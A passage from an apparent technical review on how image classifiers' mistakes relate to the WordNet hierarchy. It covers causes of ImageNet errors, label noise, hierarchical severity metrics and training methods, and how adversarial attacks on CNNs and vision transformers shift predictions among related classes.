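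Filus and colleagues suggest two causes for the link MaxViT made between "toucan" and "green mamba": green markings on both animals and similar surroundings. The supporting images don't show which is responsible, because a green snake among leaves has both. This pair is also more closely related than the others, since toucans and mambas are both vertebrates, and "vertebrate" is at level 9 on the golden retriever's path. It stands out mainly because the other classes in its group are mostly birds. A stranger link in the same group is between "robin" and "stage". Filus and colleagues attribute it to sky in the background and to musical instruments that resemble branches, but they add that it may indicate a fault in what the network has learned.

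One weakness of the method is that it picks extremes. Each class has about 500 training images, and the one closest to another class's template may be atypical or mislabeled. Looking at the twenty closest images would show whether the pattern is common. Retrieving the images closest to a third, unrelated class would also help. If the same images come up again, they are probably just unusual and provide little evidence about the pair.

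### Pairs that an attack brings out

Mopuri and colleagues found similar pairs when they attacked GoogLeNet with DeepFool, which pushes an image across the nearest class boundary. The resulting errors are not natural, but they indicate which class was already a close competitor. For brain coral and jackfruit, the network had ranked the wrong class second before the attack. The cosine between the two classes' templates is 0.23, far above the 95th percentile, and Mopuri and colleagues attribute the confusion to similar visual patterns in the objects.

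They discuss two more pairs as examples of similarity due to context. The templates for "yurt" and "alp" have a cosine similarity of 0.137, which they attribute to the sky and landscape in the photographs. But they note that in other photographs the yurt has much the same outline as a mountain, so shape could equally be the cause.

"Eggnog" and "mixing bowl" have a cosine of 0.25, and almost all the eggnog photographs have a setting close to that of a mixing bowl. "Context" may not be the right word for this. Eggnog comes in a bowl, and if the bowl in the picture is a mixing bowl, then "mixing bowl" is a correct answer that the label leaves out. No measure based on templates can distinguish this from a real mistake, so somebody has to look at the picture.

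### How common each cause is

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, five reviewers examined 676 apparent mistakes by ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights. Earlier annotators had already listed every acceptable class they could find for these photographs. ViT-3B's error rate was 10.5% with one accepted class per image and 3.7% with several, measured on slightly different sets of images, so roughly two thirds of its original errors may have been acceptable answers. Of the 676 that remained, the reviewers ruled out another 298 (44%) as mistakes because the answer was correct or debatable or the label was bad.

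That left 378 real mistakes, which the reviewers sorted by cause. Peychev and colleagues later sorted the same mistakes automatically:

| Cause | Reviewers | Automatic method | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes | 242 (64%) | 224 (59%) | 192 |
| Object outside the class list | 54 (14%) | 49 (13%) | 20 |
| Spurious correlation, such as a typical setting | 52 (14%) | 31 (8%) | 7 |
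| Unusual example of its class | 30 (8%) | 12 (3%) | 12 |
| No explanation found | 0 | 62 (16%) | 0 |

The automatic method assigns the least serious cause that fits. To detect an object outside the class list, it finds the ten most similar training images and checks whether any belongs to the same group as the predicted class. If so, it uses CLIP to choose the best name for the object from a list of WordNet concepts, some of which are not ImageNet classes. To detect a spurious correlation, the method checks whether the predicted class and a class in the image appear together in at least two other images. For example, a model predicted "ski" for an image of a ski mask and mountains, although no skis were visible.

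The automatic method and the reviewers produced similar totals in the table, but they often disagreed about individual errors. The method agreed with the reviewers on 79% of the errors they attributed to similar classes, but on only 7 of the 52 they attributed to spurious correlations. Spurious correlations are among the most likely causes of errors between distant classes, so the published shares are least reliable for the errors that WordNet can't explain.

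The reviewers also compared their verdicts with WordNet. When the predicted and true classes had the same parent, 81% of mistakes were confusions of similar classes. When the nearest shared ancestor was three levels up, 54% still were. A large WordNet distance therefore makes another cause more likely but doesn't prove there is one.

Most mistakes also involved pairs of classes that the model confused only once or twice. The two most frequent pairs, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, came up five times each. Investigating a few suspicious pairs will therefore cover only a small part of an accurate model's errors, and the rest have to be examined image by image.

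To find the cause of a single error, the reviewers retrieved the ten training photographs most similar to the misclassified image. ViT-3B had classified one hammer as a shovel, and all ten retrieved photographs showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers use for testing, was upright or outdoors. In another case, the model predicted "dishwasher" for a photograph without one, and eight of the ten retrieved training photographs were labelled "dishwasher" but showed only cluttered dishes, with no machine in view.

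### Wrong labels

The best recent evidence on labels comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every immediately noticeable object that belongs to an ImageNet class. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33% of the images show more than one class, and 3.8% show none.

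The share of images with several classes depends heavily on how carefully annotators look. Estimates from earlier relabelling projects range from 11% to 22%. Volkov and colleagues began by labelling every visible object, but stopped when they were zooming in on things a few dozen pixels wide.

Label errors are much more common among the images that classifiers get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new labels to check the mistakes of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had a wrong label. Of those that all 66 classifiers misclassified, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object where no classifier named a class present in the image.

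When many networks predict a class other than an image's label, the label is the first thing to check, however far apart the labelled and predicted classes are in WordNet. The exact percentages are less certain. Guo reports that the new labels and an earlier set agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators suggestions from a detector and OpenCLIP, which may have biased them towards the answers that models tend to give.

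Some labels are ambiguous because the classes are poorly defined or overlap. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals with the help of ecologists, and found that 11.5% have no clear definition and 11.9% overlap with another class. The reviewers of ViT-3B had to merge several classes for the same reason, including "sunglass" with "sunglasses" and "monitor" with "screen".

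### Explaining a choice between two classes

Supporting images show which photographs of one class resemble another class, but not what in them makes the difference. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, address this by asking why a network chose class $a$ rather than class $b$. They first break down the features of class $a$'s images into ten recurring patterns, which they call concepts. Each image's features are then approximately a sum,

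$$h \approx \sum_i u_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ in the network's features and $u_i$, which is never negative, is the amount of it in the image. People can interpret a concept by looking at the image crops in which it is strongest.

The next step is to divide the difference between the two classes' scores among the concepts. Visser and colleagues use a general technique called integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of each concept as its amount grows from zero to its actual value. They apply it to the last features before the class scores. The scores are linear in these features, so the result reduces to

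$$\text{CCI}_i = u_i\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot v_i,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the class templates. A positive value means that the concept favours $a$ over $b$, and a negative value the reverse. A concept that raises both scores equally gets zero, even if it is very important for recognising $a$.

The main example is the beagle and the English foxhound. One concept found in beagle images favoured the foxhound. Several others raised both breeds' scores and largely cancelled out, presumably because they represent features common to hounds. More of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle over the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often.

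To test the method, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts from the network's features for 202 pairs of classes. Removing them changed the difference in scores more than removing two random concepts did. The method's advantage over an ordinary ranking, which considers only class $a$, was clearest for concepts that favoured class $b$.

They then compared the results with the ImageNet hierarchy for 12 target classes. For each target they chose alternatives at increasing distances in WordNet, removed the top two concepts and measured two changes. One was the change in the score difference between the two classes, $\Delta_{\text{pair}}$. The other was the change in the difference between a broader group, such as all dogs, and everything else, $\Delta_{\text{group}}$. The ratio

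$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{pair}}}{\Delta_{\text{pair}}+\Delta_{\text{group}}}$$

is near 1 if the concepts matter mainly for the pair and near 0 if they matter mainly for the group. It tended to rise as the alternative class became more distant and as the group became broader. For the beagle and the foxhound it was low at the level of dogs, so removing the concepts that best separated the two also removed much of what identified the animal as a dog.

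This agreement with WordNet is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy to pass. When two classes share a feature, removing it lowers both scores and hardly changes the difference between them. When the classes are distant, only one score falls, so the difference changes more. Any network in which related classes share features should therefore show a similar pattern, whether or not a person would recognise the ten concepts.

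Visser and colleagues discuss only dogs in detail, but their method seems well suited to pairs like the coral reef and the rock beauty. The background is the more likely cause of the error if the concept that most favours "rock beauty" is strongest in crops of open water, while a second object is more likely if that concept is strongest in crops of fish.

### Testing a suspected cause

To confirm a cause, an experimenter must change it and nothing else. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a coral reef "rock beauty", a species of fish, and a fish is visible. The experimenter could erase the fish and fill the gap with coral. If the network still predicts "rock beauty", the reef alone is enough to produce the error. If the score for "rock beauty" falls sharply, the fish was necessary. Pasting the fish onto a plain background shows whether the fish is enough without the reef. Editing leaves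 traces that can affect the score, so the experimenter should also replace an equally large patch of coral elsewhere and subtract the effect of that edit.

The other pairs need different edits. Changing the green markings on the toucan and the mamba to another colour would test whether colour causes the error, and replacing the leaves around them would test whether the setting does. Putting the yurt on a plain background would remove the sky and landscape but keep its outline. Each test should measure how much the edit changes the difference between the two classes' scores over many photographs, because a single prediction may flip for incidental reasons.

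Cropping is an easier way to remove the background, but it changes more than the background. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each image to its largest labelled object, the accuracy of the conventional classifier EVA-02 fell from 91% to 81%. With crops of all labelled objects, many of them small, it fell to 58%. The accuracy of Gemma 4, a multimodal model, fell less in both tests. Some of the loss probably comes from missing context, but some may occur because classifiers trained on whole photographs have seen few tight crops of small objects. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the new errors were confusions with distant classes.

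Editing a photograph shows what the network responds to, but finding out why it learned to do so requires changing the training data. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that 797 validation images also occur in the training set, every one of them under a different label. Removing the copies and training a new ResNet-50 raised accuracy on those 797 images from 27% to 40%, while accuracy on the full validation set stayed at 76%. The conflicting labels had therefore caused some of the errors on these images, which could not have been discovered by looking only at the pictures.

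## Scoring how severe a classifier's mistakes are

To compare whole classifiers, researchers score each answer by its distance from the true class in the hierarchy and average the scores, because investigating mistakes one at a time is too slow. The choice of distance measure matters less than which images researchers include in the average.

### The scores in use

The most common score is LCS height, which is how far the LCS of the predicted and true classes is above the end of its longest branch. The density measure of Deng, Berg and colleagues uses the same height. A correct answer scores 0. Bertinetto and colleagues also tried the Jiang-Conrath distance and saw no meaningful difference. They advise thinking of height as a logarithm, because the number of classes below an ancestor grows exponentially with its height.

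Tree-induced error is the number of links on the path between the true class and the predicted class. Labeling a golden retriever "garbage truck" gives an error of 22 on the WordNet paths given earlier.

Hierarchical precision and recall compare ancestors. If $A(c)$ is the set containing class $c$ and everything above it, $\hat c$ is the predicted class and $c$ the true one, then

$$P_H = \frac{|A(\hat c)\cap A(c)|}{|A(\hat c)|}, \qquad R_H = \frac{|A(\hat c)\cap A(c)|}{|A(c)|}.$$

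The truck and the retriever share four concepts, so precision is 4/12 (0.33) and recall is 4/18 (0.22). Hierarchical F1 combines the two into $2\times4/(12+18)$, or 0.27. This score equals the Wu-Palmer similarity of the two classes, as long as each class has a single path to the root.

### Averaging over mistakes or over all images

Mistake severity is the average distance over wrong answers only. The alternative is to average over all images, counting each correct answer as zero. A simple equation connects them:

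$$\text{mean over all images} = \text{error rate} \times \text{mistake severity}.$$

Error rates usually differ between classifiers much more than the severity of their mistakes does, so mean severity over all images mostly reflects the error rate. The organisers of the ImageNet contest found early on that their hierarchical score ranked the entries in the same order as ordinary error did, and dropped it.

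The same problem affects recent work on vision-language models. In *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision–Language Models*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their model AURORA and several others on ImageNet. The table shows four of these models, including SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP. The last column is the tree-induced error divided by the error rate, assuming that correct answers count as zero.

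| Model | Accuracy | Tree-induced error | Precision | Recall | Links per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32.7% | 4.43 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 6.6 |
| SigLIP | 34.3% | 4.22 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| HyCoCLIP | 36.4% | 3.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 6.2 |
| AURORA | 41.5% | 3.62 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 6.2 |

About 70% of AURORA's improvement over CLIP in tree-induced error comes from making fewer mistakes, though Luo and colleagues take the better scores as a sign of closer agreement with the hierarchy. AURORA's tree-induced error is 18% lower than CLIP's, but its wrong predictions are on average only 6% closer to the true class in the hierarchy, and hardly closer than HyCoCLIP's.

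Hierarchical scores are more informative when a method is designed to prevent distant mistakes. Erdelez, Mettes and Bozorgtabar (2026), in *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, trained models to recognise each class's parent as well as the class, and added part of the parent's score to the class's score. This can correct a mistake between classes with different parents. For one satellite image, the class scores favoured "pasture land", but adding the score for the parent "built-up area" changed the result to the correct answer, "residential buildings". The method can't correct mistakes between classes that share a parent, such as mistaking an MD-87 airliner for an MD-90, because both receive the same addition. On classes absent from training, the tree-induced error of their best version fell from 2.17 to 2.02, averaged over 11 datasets.

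### How extra mistakes can improve the score

A model can improve its mistake severity by making more mistakes, which is a worse defect than repeating the error rate. Suppose four models each classify 1,000 images, and every mistake is at distance 1 or distance 8.

| Model | Mistakes at distance 1 | Mistakes at distance 8 | Accuracy | Mean over mistakes | Mean over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
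| A | 100 | 100 | 80% | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 70% | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| C | 900 | 100 | 0% | 1.7 | 1.70 |
| D | 10 | 105 | 88.5% | 7.4 | 0.85 |

Model B makes as many distant mistakes as model A, plus 100 mild ones. Its severity is therefore lower, 3.3 against 4.5, but its mean over all images is higher. Model C gets every image wrong and has the lowest severity of all. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, give the general rule that extra mistakes lower the severity whenever they are milder on average than the existing ones.

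They recommend the mean over all images instead. That would rank A above B and C, but it would also rank D above A, although D makes five more distant mistakes. Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, object to this mean because it favours whichever model makes fewer mistakes overall. Neither average is enough by itself, so the safest report gives the number of mistakes at each distance, or at least both the severity and the error rate.

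### Severity over the years

Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known networks on ImageNet and found that the error rate had fallen sharply over the years, while the distribution of the mistakes' severity had hardly changed. They suspect this is partly because few modern training methods use the relations between classes.

Networks have reduced mild and distant mistakes at about the same rate, so severity has stayed constant even though distant mistakes have become less common. For example, a network that halves its mistakes at every distance makes half as many distant mistakes but keeps the same severity. Some of the remaining distant mistakes are correct answers that the single ImageNet label leaves out, and better training can't remove those.

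### Two ways of training with the hierarchy

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two changes to the standard loss. The hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of a class into a chain of choices from the root down. The probability of "tabby", for example, is the probability of "house cat" times the probability of "tabby" given "house cat". The loss becomes

$$-\sum_l \lambda_l \log p\big(c^{(l)} \mid c^{(l+1)}\big),$$

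where $c^{(0)}$ is the true class, $c^{(l+1)}$ is the parent of $c^{(l)}$, and the weight $\lambda_l$ shrinks exponentially with depth. A setting called $\alpha$ controls how fast it shrinks. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary loss.

For the tabby photograph from the start, the network gives probabilities of 0.72 to "tabby", 0.27 to "tiger cat" and 0.01 to "tiger". The ordinary loss is 0.33, and it stays the same if "tiger cat" and "tiger" swap probabilities. If the choice among house cats counts half as much as the choice between house cats and tigers, the loss is 0.17 before the swap and 0.32 after it, so training penalises the network more for giving probability to "tiger" than to "tiger cat".

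The other method, soft labels, keeps the ordinary loss but changes the label. It spreads the probability over all the classes instead of assigning it all to the true class $c$. Each class $a$ gets a share proportional to $e^{-\beta d(a,c)}$, where $d(a,c)$ is the height of the LCS of $a$ and $c$ divided by the height of the whole tree. A large $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on $c$, and a small one spreads it almost evenly.

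They tested both methods with a ResNet-18 on tieredImageNet-H, which has 608 ImageNet classes in a WordNet tree of height 13, and on iNaturalist 2019, which has 1,010 classes in a biological taxonomy.

| Training | Error rate | Mistake severity | Mean over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **tieredImageNet-H** | | | |
| Ordinary loss | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Hierarchical loss, α = 0.2 | 32.3% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
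| Hierarchical loss, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| **iNaturalist 2019** | | | |
| Ordinary loss | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Hierarchical loss, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| Hierarchical loss, α = 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

The stronger settings lower severity but also reduce accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points. For soft labels, the formula explains this drop. With $\beta=5$ and a tree of height 13, a class at LCS height 1 gets 68% as much of the label as the true class, so the loss penalizes the network only slightly for confusing the two.

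The weaker settings appear to improve results on iNaturalist with no trade-off, possibly because the baseline was undertrained. Karthik and colleagues repeated the experiment without shrinking the images beforehand, which made all the networks more accurate. The ordinary loss then did slightly better than soft labels with $\beta=30$, both in error rate (40.4% against 41.8%) and in the mean over all images (0.96 against 0.98).

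### Fewer distant mistakes, or more mild ones?

Karthik and colleagues then counted the mistakes at each distance. With stronger hierarchical settings, the networks made more mild mistakes and about the same number of distant ones, so they mostly behaved like model B.

The published averages are consistent with this for tieredImageNet-H. Per 100 images, going from the ordinary loss to the hierarchical loss with $\alpha=0.5$ adds 5.7 mistakes and raises the total distance by 25. This would happen if the network kept all its old mistakes and added new ones at an average distance of 4.4, well below the old average of 6.97.

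On iNaturalist, the same calculation gives an average distance of 0.7 for the new mistakes, which is impossible because every mistake has a distance of at least 1. Some of the old mistakes must therefore have become milder or disappeared. The smallest improvement that would fit the figures is only about 2% of the original total distance, so the main criticism still holds.

Training with the hierarchy can also make a network's probabilities unreliable. A network is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. On tieredImageNet-H, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points with the ordinary loss and 59 points with soft labels at $\beta=5$. A standard correction reduced the 59-point gap to 11.

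### Choosing the least risky answer

Karthik and colleagues suggest leaving the training alone and changing how the network picks its answer. Instead of the most probable class, it picks the one with the lowest expected distance from the truth,

$$\text{risk}(k) = \sum_j C_{kj}\,p_j,$$

where $C_{kj}$ is the LCS height for classes $k$ and $j$, and $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. This is a textbook method called conditional risk minimisation.

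Suppose a network gives a picture the probabilities 0.40 for "garbage truck", 0.35 for "golden retriever" and 0.25 for "husky". The two dog classes are at distance 1 from each other and 8 from the truck. Answering "garbage truck" has a risk of $8\times0.60 = 4.8$. Answering "golden retriever" has a risk of $8\times0.40 + 1\times0.25 = 3.45$, and "husky" has 3.55. The method therefore answers "golden retriever". "Garbage truck" is the most probable single class, but the picture is more likely to show a dog, with a total probability of 0.60.

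The method rarely changes the top answer in practice, because modern networks often give one class a probability above 0.5, and such a class always has the lowest risk. Switching from it to another class at height $h$ adds at least $h$ times the first class's probability to the risk and removes at most $h$ times the other classes' combined probability. When Garg and colleagues applied the method to ordinary networks, severity fell from 2.35 to 2.31 on CIFAR-100, from 2.39 to 2.33 on iNaturalist and from 7.05 to 6.99 on tieredImageNet-H, with almost no change in accuracy.

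The method has a much larger effect on the lower-ranked answers. On CIFAR-100, the average distance of the five highest-ranked classes fell from 2.24 to 1.11. This is useful if a person will choose from a short list, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned the hierarchy. Once the network is fairly certain of the top class, the method mainly fills the list with that class's neighbours, which improves the score. The method also produced large gains when Karthik and colleagues shuffled the classes in the hierarchy, so that the neighbours had nothing in common.

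### Learning features that fit the hierarchy

Garg and colleagues returned to training, aiming to make mistakes less severe while keeping the error rate constant. Their network has one classifier for each level of the hierarchy, all using the same features. Only the finest classifier learns from the true labels. Each coarser one learns to match, for each group, the sum of the probabilities that the level below gives to the group's members. The loss also separates images from different groups and aligns each group's template with the sum of its members' templates.

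| Dataset | Error rate, ordinary | Error rate, new method | Severity, ordinary | Severity, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 22.3% | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 36.4% | 36.4% | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| tieredImageNet-H | 30.6% | 30.5% | 7.05 | 7.03 |

On CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, the average mistake became about 5% milder. The error rate didn't rise, so extra mild mistakes can't explain the drop. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain came from aligning the templates. Without the part of the loss that aligns them, severity was 2.32.

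The change on tieredImageNet-H is within the variation between training runs. Most classes there have no very close neighbour in the tree, so even the mildest possible mistake has a height above 1. This keeps the averages high and is one reason improvements are hard to see.

### Steering errors with human ratings

LCS height stands in for what people would consider a bad mistake. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, compared WordNet with actual human judgements as a guide for training. They wanted "explicable" mistakes, the kind that don't surprise a user. Their loss gives partial credit for wrong classes, with weights from one of three sources:

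- about 511,000 labels that 2,571 people had given to individual CIFAR-10 images;
- a survey in which 50 people rated how reasonable it would be to confuse each pair of classes;
- WordNet path similarity.

On the CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy was 91.9% with ordinary training, 83.6% with the image labels, 91.2% with the survey and 86.0% with WordNet. On a harder set of new photographs, people rated the networks' mistakes from 0 (highly unreasonable) to 4 (highly reasonable). The ordinary network's mistakes averaged 0.74, and those of the other three averaged between 1.73 and 1.80. The small survey therefore gave nearly all the improvement in ratings while lowering accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

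For ImageNet, Olmo and colleagues used only WordNet. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.7%, and the average rating of 50 mistakes rose from 1.46 to 2.90. Every network in the comparison got all the rated images wrong, so the rating can't have risen because of extra mild mistakes. But they chose these images from mistakes far from the true class, where there was most room for improvement, so the effect on all mistakes is probably much smaller. On CIFAR-100 images that both networks got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 69% of the time. The WordNet-trained network's answer was closer to the true class in 18% of cases, and the ordinary network's was closer in 13%.

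### Steering errors with altered images

Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, tried to bring related classes together by altering the training images. For each CIFAR-100 image, they picked one of the five classes with the highest path similarity to the image's own class and changed the pixels to shift the network's prediction towards it. In the most successful version, they labelled the altered image half as the original class and half as the target, and finished with 100 epochs of ordinary training.

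On clean images, the ordinary network had the mildest mistakes. The new method helped on images degraded by, for example, blur or a change in contrast. At the highest of five levels of damage, a larger share of its mistakes stayed within the correct CIFAR-100 group for 15 of 19 types of damage, but at the lowest level the ordinary network did best on 11 types. Because these shares are calculated only over mistakes, making more mild mistakes also raises them, which could account for part of the gain.

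Their attempts failed without the final ordinary training. The altered images had taught the network to ignore faint patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the class. Its mistakes were then further from the correct class, although one would expect a network that ignores those patterns to make more human-like mistakes. Abreu and colleagues suggest that the faint patterns may be similar in related classes.

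### Do errors follow meaning or appearance?

Bertinetto and colleagues tested whether training can make a network's mistakes follow any hierarchy, even one that doesn't reflect visual similarity. They randomly rearranged the hierarchy, trained on the result and measured severity on the same rearranged hierarchy. The scores were much worse than with the real one. This is partly automatic, because a network that confuses similar-looking classes will score badly when the hierarchy places those classes far apart. But training had rewarded mistakes between classes that the new hierarchy placed close together, and this couldn't make up for their lack of visual resemblance. In several settings the error rate was lower with the random hierarchy, perhaps because the network had largely failed to follow it.

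In *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2023) tried more directly to set semantic similarity against visual similarity. They regrouped 25 CIFAR-100 classes so that each group had one flower, one piece of furniture, one insect, one carnivore and one vehicle, such as rose, couch, butterfly, lion and motorcycle. They then used an image generator to produce hybrids within each group, such as a butterfly that partly resembles a couch, and added these to the training images.

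On clean images, the share of mistakes within the new groups was about the same as after ordinary training. It rose only on test images altered to cause errors. The hybrids also work by giving the classes a shared visual feature, so even this success depended on appearance.

These experiments suggest that classifiers mainly confuse classes that look alike, and that they confuse neighbouring WordNet classes to the extent that those classes look alike. Training can shift errors somewhat towards related classes when a picture could fit several classes, but it has much less effect when the wrong class it favours looks nothing like the picture.

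### Whose costs does the score represent?

WordNet distance measures how similar two classes are in kind, not how harmful it is to confuse them. An edible mushroom and a deadly one may be neighbours in WordNet, so mistaking the deadly one for the edible one would count as a mild error. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a system that separates child-safe objects from dangerous ones, where confusing a knife with a spoon could be serious. The distance can also understate social harm. Olmo and colleagues mention software that labelled a dark-skinned person as a primate, a deeply offensive error that would count as a near miss in a biological taxonomy.

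The score can also overstate how severe an error is. Olmo and colleagues imagine a self-driving car in Australia that mistakes a kangaroo for a boy. The mistake looks strange, but the car would still stop, whereas mistaking the kangaroo for a bottle could cause a crash.

LCS height is also the same in both directions, but the harm from real mistakes often isn't. Throwing away an edible mushroom wastes a meal, whereas eating a deadly one can kill. The risk formula can account for this if we replace the heights with estimates of real harm. Suppose a network assigns a 90% probability to "edible" and 10% to "deadly", and eating a deadly mushroom is 1,000 times as bad as wasting an edible one. The expected harm is $0.10\times1{,}000 = 100$ for answering "edible" and $0.90\times1 = 0.9$ for answering "deadly", so the formula selects "deadly" despite its lower probability. The rule that a class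 with a probability above 0.5 always wins holds for LCS heights, but not for harms as unequal as these.

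## Judging attacks by the wrong class they produce

The usual score for an adversarial attack ignores both harm and similarity. It is the fooling rate, the share of attacked images whose predicted class changes:

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat c_i^{\,\text{after}} \neq \hat c_i^{\,\text{before}}\right],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they match. An attack that turns every golden retriever into a Labrador therefore scores as high as one that turns them all into garbage trucks. On ImageNet, an attack on a dog can succeed in more than a hundred ways without the network ever answering with anything but a breed of dog.

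### Three other measures

Mopuri and colleagues proposed three measures to show what the fooling rate leaves out. The first is the fooling rate at rank K (FR@K), which counts an attack as successful only if the original class drops out of the K highest-scoring classes. If "golden retriever" falls from first place to third, the attack succeeds at K = 1 and K = 2 but fails at K = 5. FR@K measures how far the original class falls but not which classes overtake it, so "golden retriever" could fall to fiftieth place with only other dog classes above it.

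The other two measures do depend on the new class. Mean semantic confusion is the share of images for which the Wu-Palmer similarity (WUP) of the old and new classes is below 0.7. Mean visual confusion is the share for which the cosine between the two class templates is below 0.1. About 95% of all class pairs fall below each threshold, so a switch to a random class would nearly always count. Only switches to the most similar 5% of classes, about 50 per class on average, would not count.

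The WUP threshold is stricter in some branches than in others. On the WordNet paths used earlier, the golden retriever is at level 18, a tabby cat is at level 16, and their LCS, "carnivore", is at level 12. Their similarity is 24/34, or 0.71, so turning a retriever into a tabby counts as a near miss. Two classes at level 8 with an LCS at level 5 have a similarity of only 10/16, or 0.63, so switching them counts as a serious error, although fewer links separate them.

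Both measures, like the mean distance over all images, combine how often the prediction is wrong with how far off it is. Dividing either measure by the fooling rate separates these two factors.

### Seven attacks on four networks

Mopuri and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on 10,000 validation images that the networks had classified correctly. They used the five attacks described at the start and two more. I-FGSM-LL repeats small FGSM steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and GD-UAP is a universal perturbation computed without any images. Most attacks could change each pixel value by at most 10. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had no such limit because they search for the smallest change that works.

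The table gives the area under the FR@K curve for K up to 100. A value near 1 means the attack usually pushed the original class far down the ranking, and a value near 0 means the class stayed close to the top.

| Network | PGD | I-FGSM-LL | GD-UAP | FGSM | Universal perturbation | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
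| GoogLeNet | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| VGG-19 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool had a high fooling rate, but it almost always just swapped the top two classes, and it never pushed the original class below third place. The Carlini-Wagner attack behaved similarly at the settings used here, and stronger settings visibly distorted the images. These two attacks also caused the least semantic confusion.

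DeepFool stops as soon as the prediction changes, so its score doesn't measure how far from the original class an attacker could push the prediction. PGD moved the original class far down the ranking on the same four networks. A network whose errors under DeepFool are all close to the correct class in WordNet may still make distant errors under another attack.

Universal perturbations caused more semantic confusion than attacks tailored to each image. When Mopuri and colleagues added one to all 50,000 validation images, GoogLeNet's new predictions covered only 17% of the classes, or about 170. It assigned many kinds of images to a few dominant classes. The added pattern is the same whatever the photograph shows, so there is little reason to expect the new class to resemble the old one. Even so, the universal perturbations also changed some predictions from one kind of dog to another.

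The networks are harder to rank because their order depends on the measure. ResNet-152 had the least semantic confusion but the most visual confusion. This may be partly because Mopuri and colleagues used the same threshold of 0.1 for every network's templates but based it on GoogLeNet. They report that the networks' similarities vary little, with an average variance of 0.0006, but that is a standard deviation of about 0.024, or a quarter of the threshold. If one network's cosines are slightly lower overall, more of its errors will count as visually distant.

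### Why untargeted attacks produce near misses

An untargeted attack may produce any wrong class, but in practice it produces some more often than others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) gives the example of attacked cat images, which networks tend to classify as dogs.

The standard loss explains much of this. For an image of class $c$ with features $h$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest is

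$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}(-\log p_c) = \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(w_k - w_c).$$

Each term pushes the features away from the true class's template and towards the template of a wrong class $k$, with a weight equal to the current probability of $k$. For the tabby photograph, with probabilities of 0.72 for "tabby", 0.27 for "tiger cat" and 0.01 for "tiger", the push towards "tiger cat" has 27 times the weight of the push towards "tiger". An attack can change the features only by changing pixels, so it won't follow this direction exactly, but it starts with a strong bias towards the most probable wrong class. That class is often related to the true class, for the same reasons that ordinary errors often are.

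### Where transferred attacks land

Attackers often can't inspect the network they want to fool. In a transfer attack, they use a network of their own to compute how to alter an image, and hope the altered image also fools the target. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong classes such attacks produce.

The experiment started with 19,025 validation images that all seven networks, five convolutional and two vision transformers, classified correctly. PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on these images produced 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another. In 71.1% of them, the new prediction was among the top five classes for the unaltered image. The true class was already ranked first, so only four of those five classes were wrong, and a wrong class chosen at random would be one of them 0.4% of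 the time.

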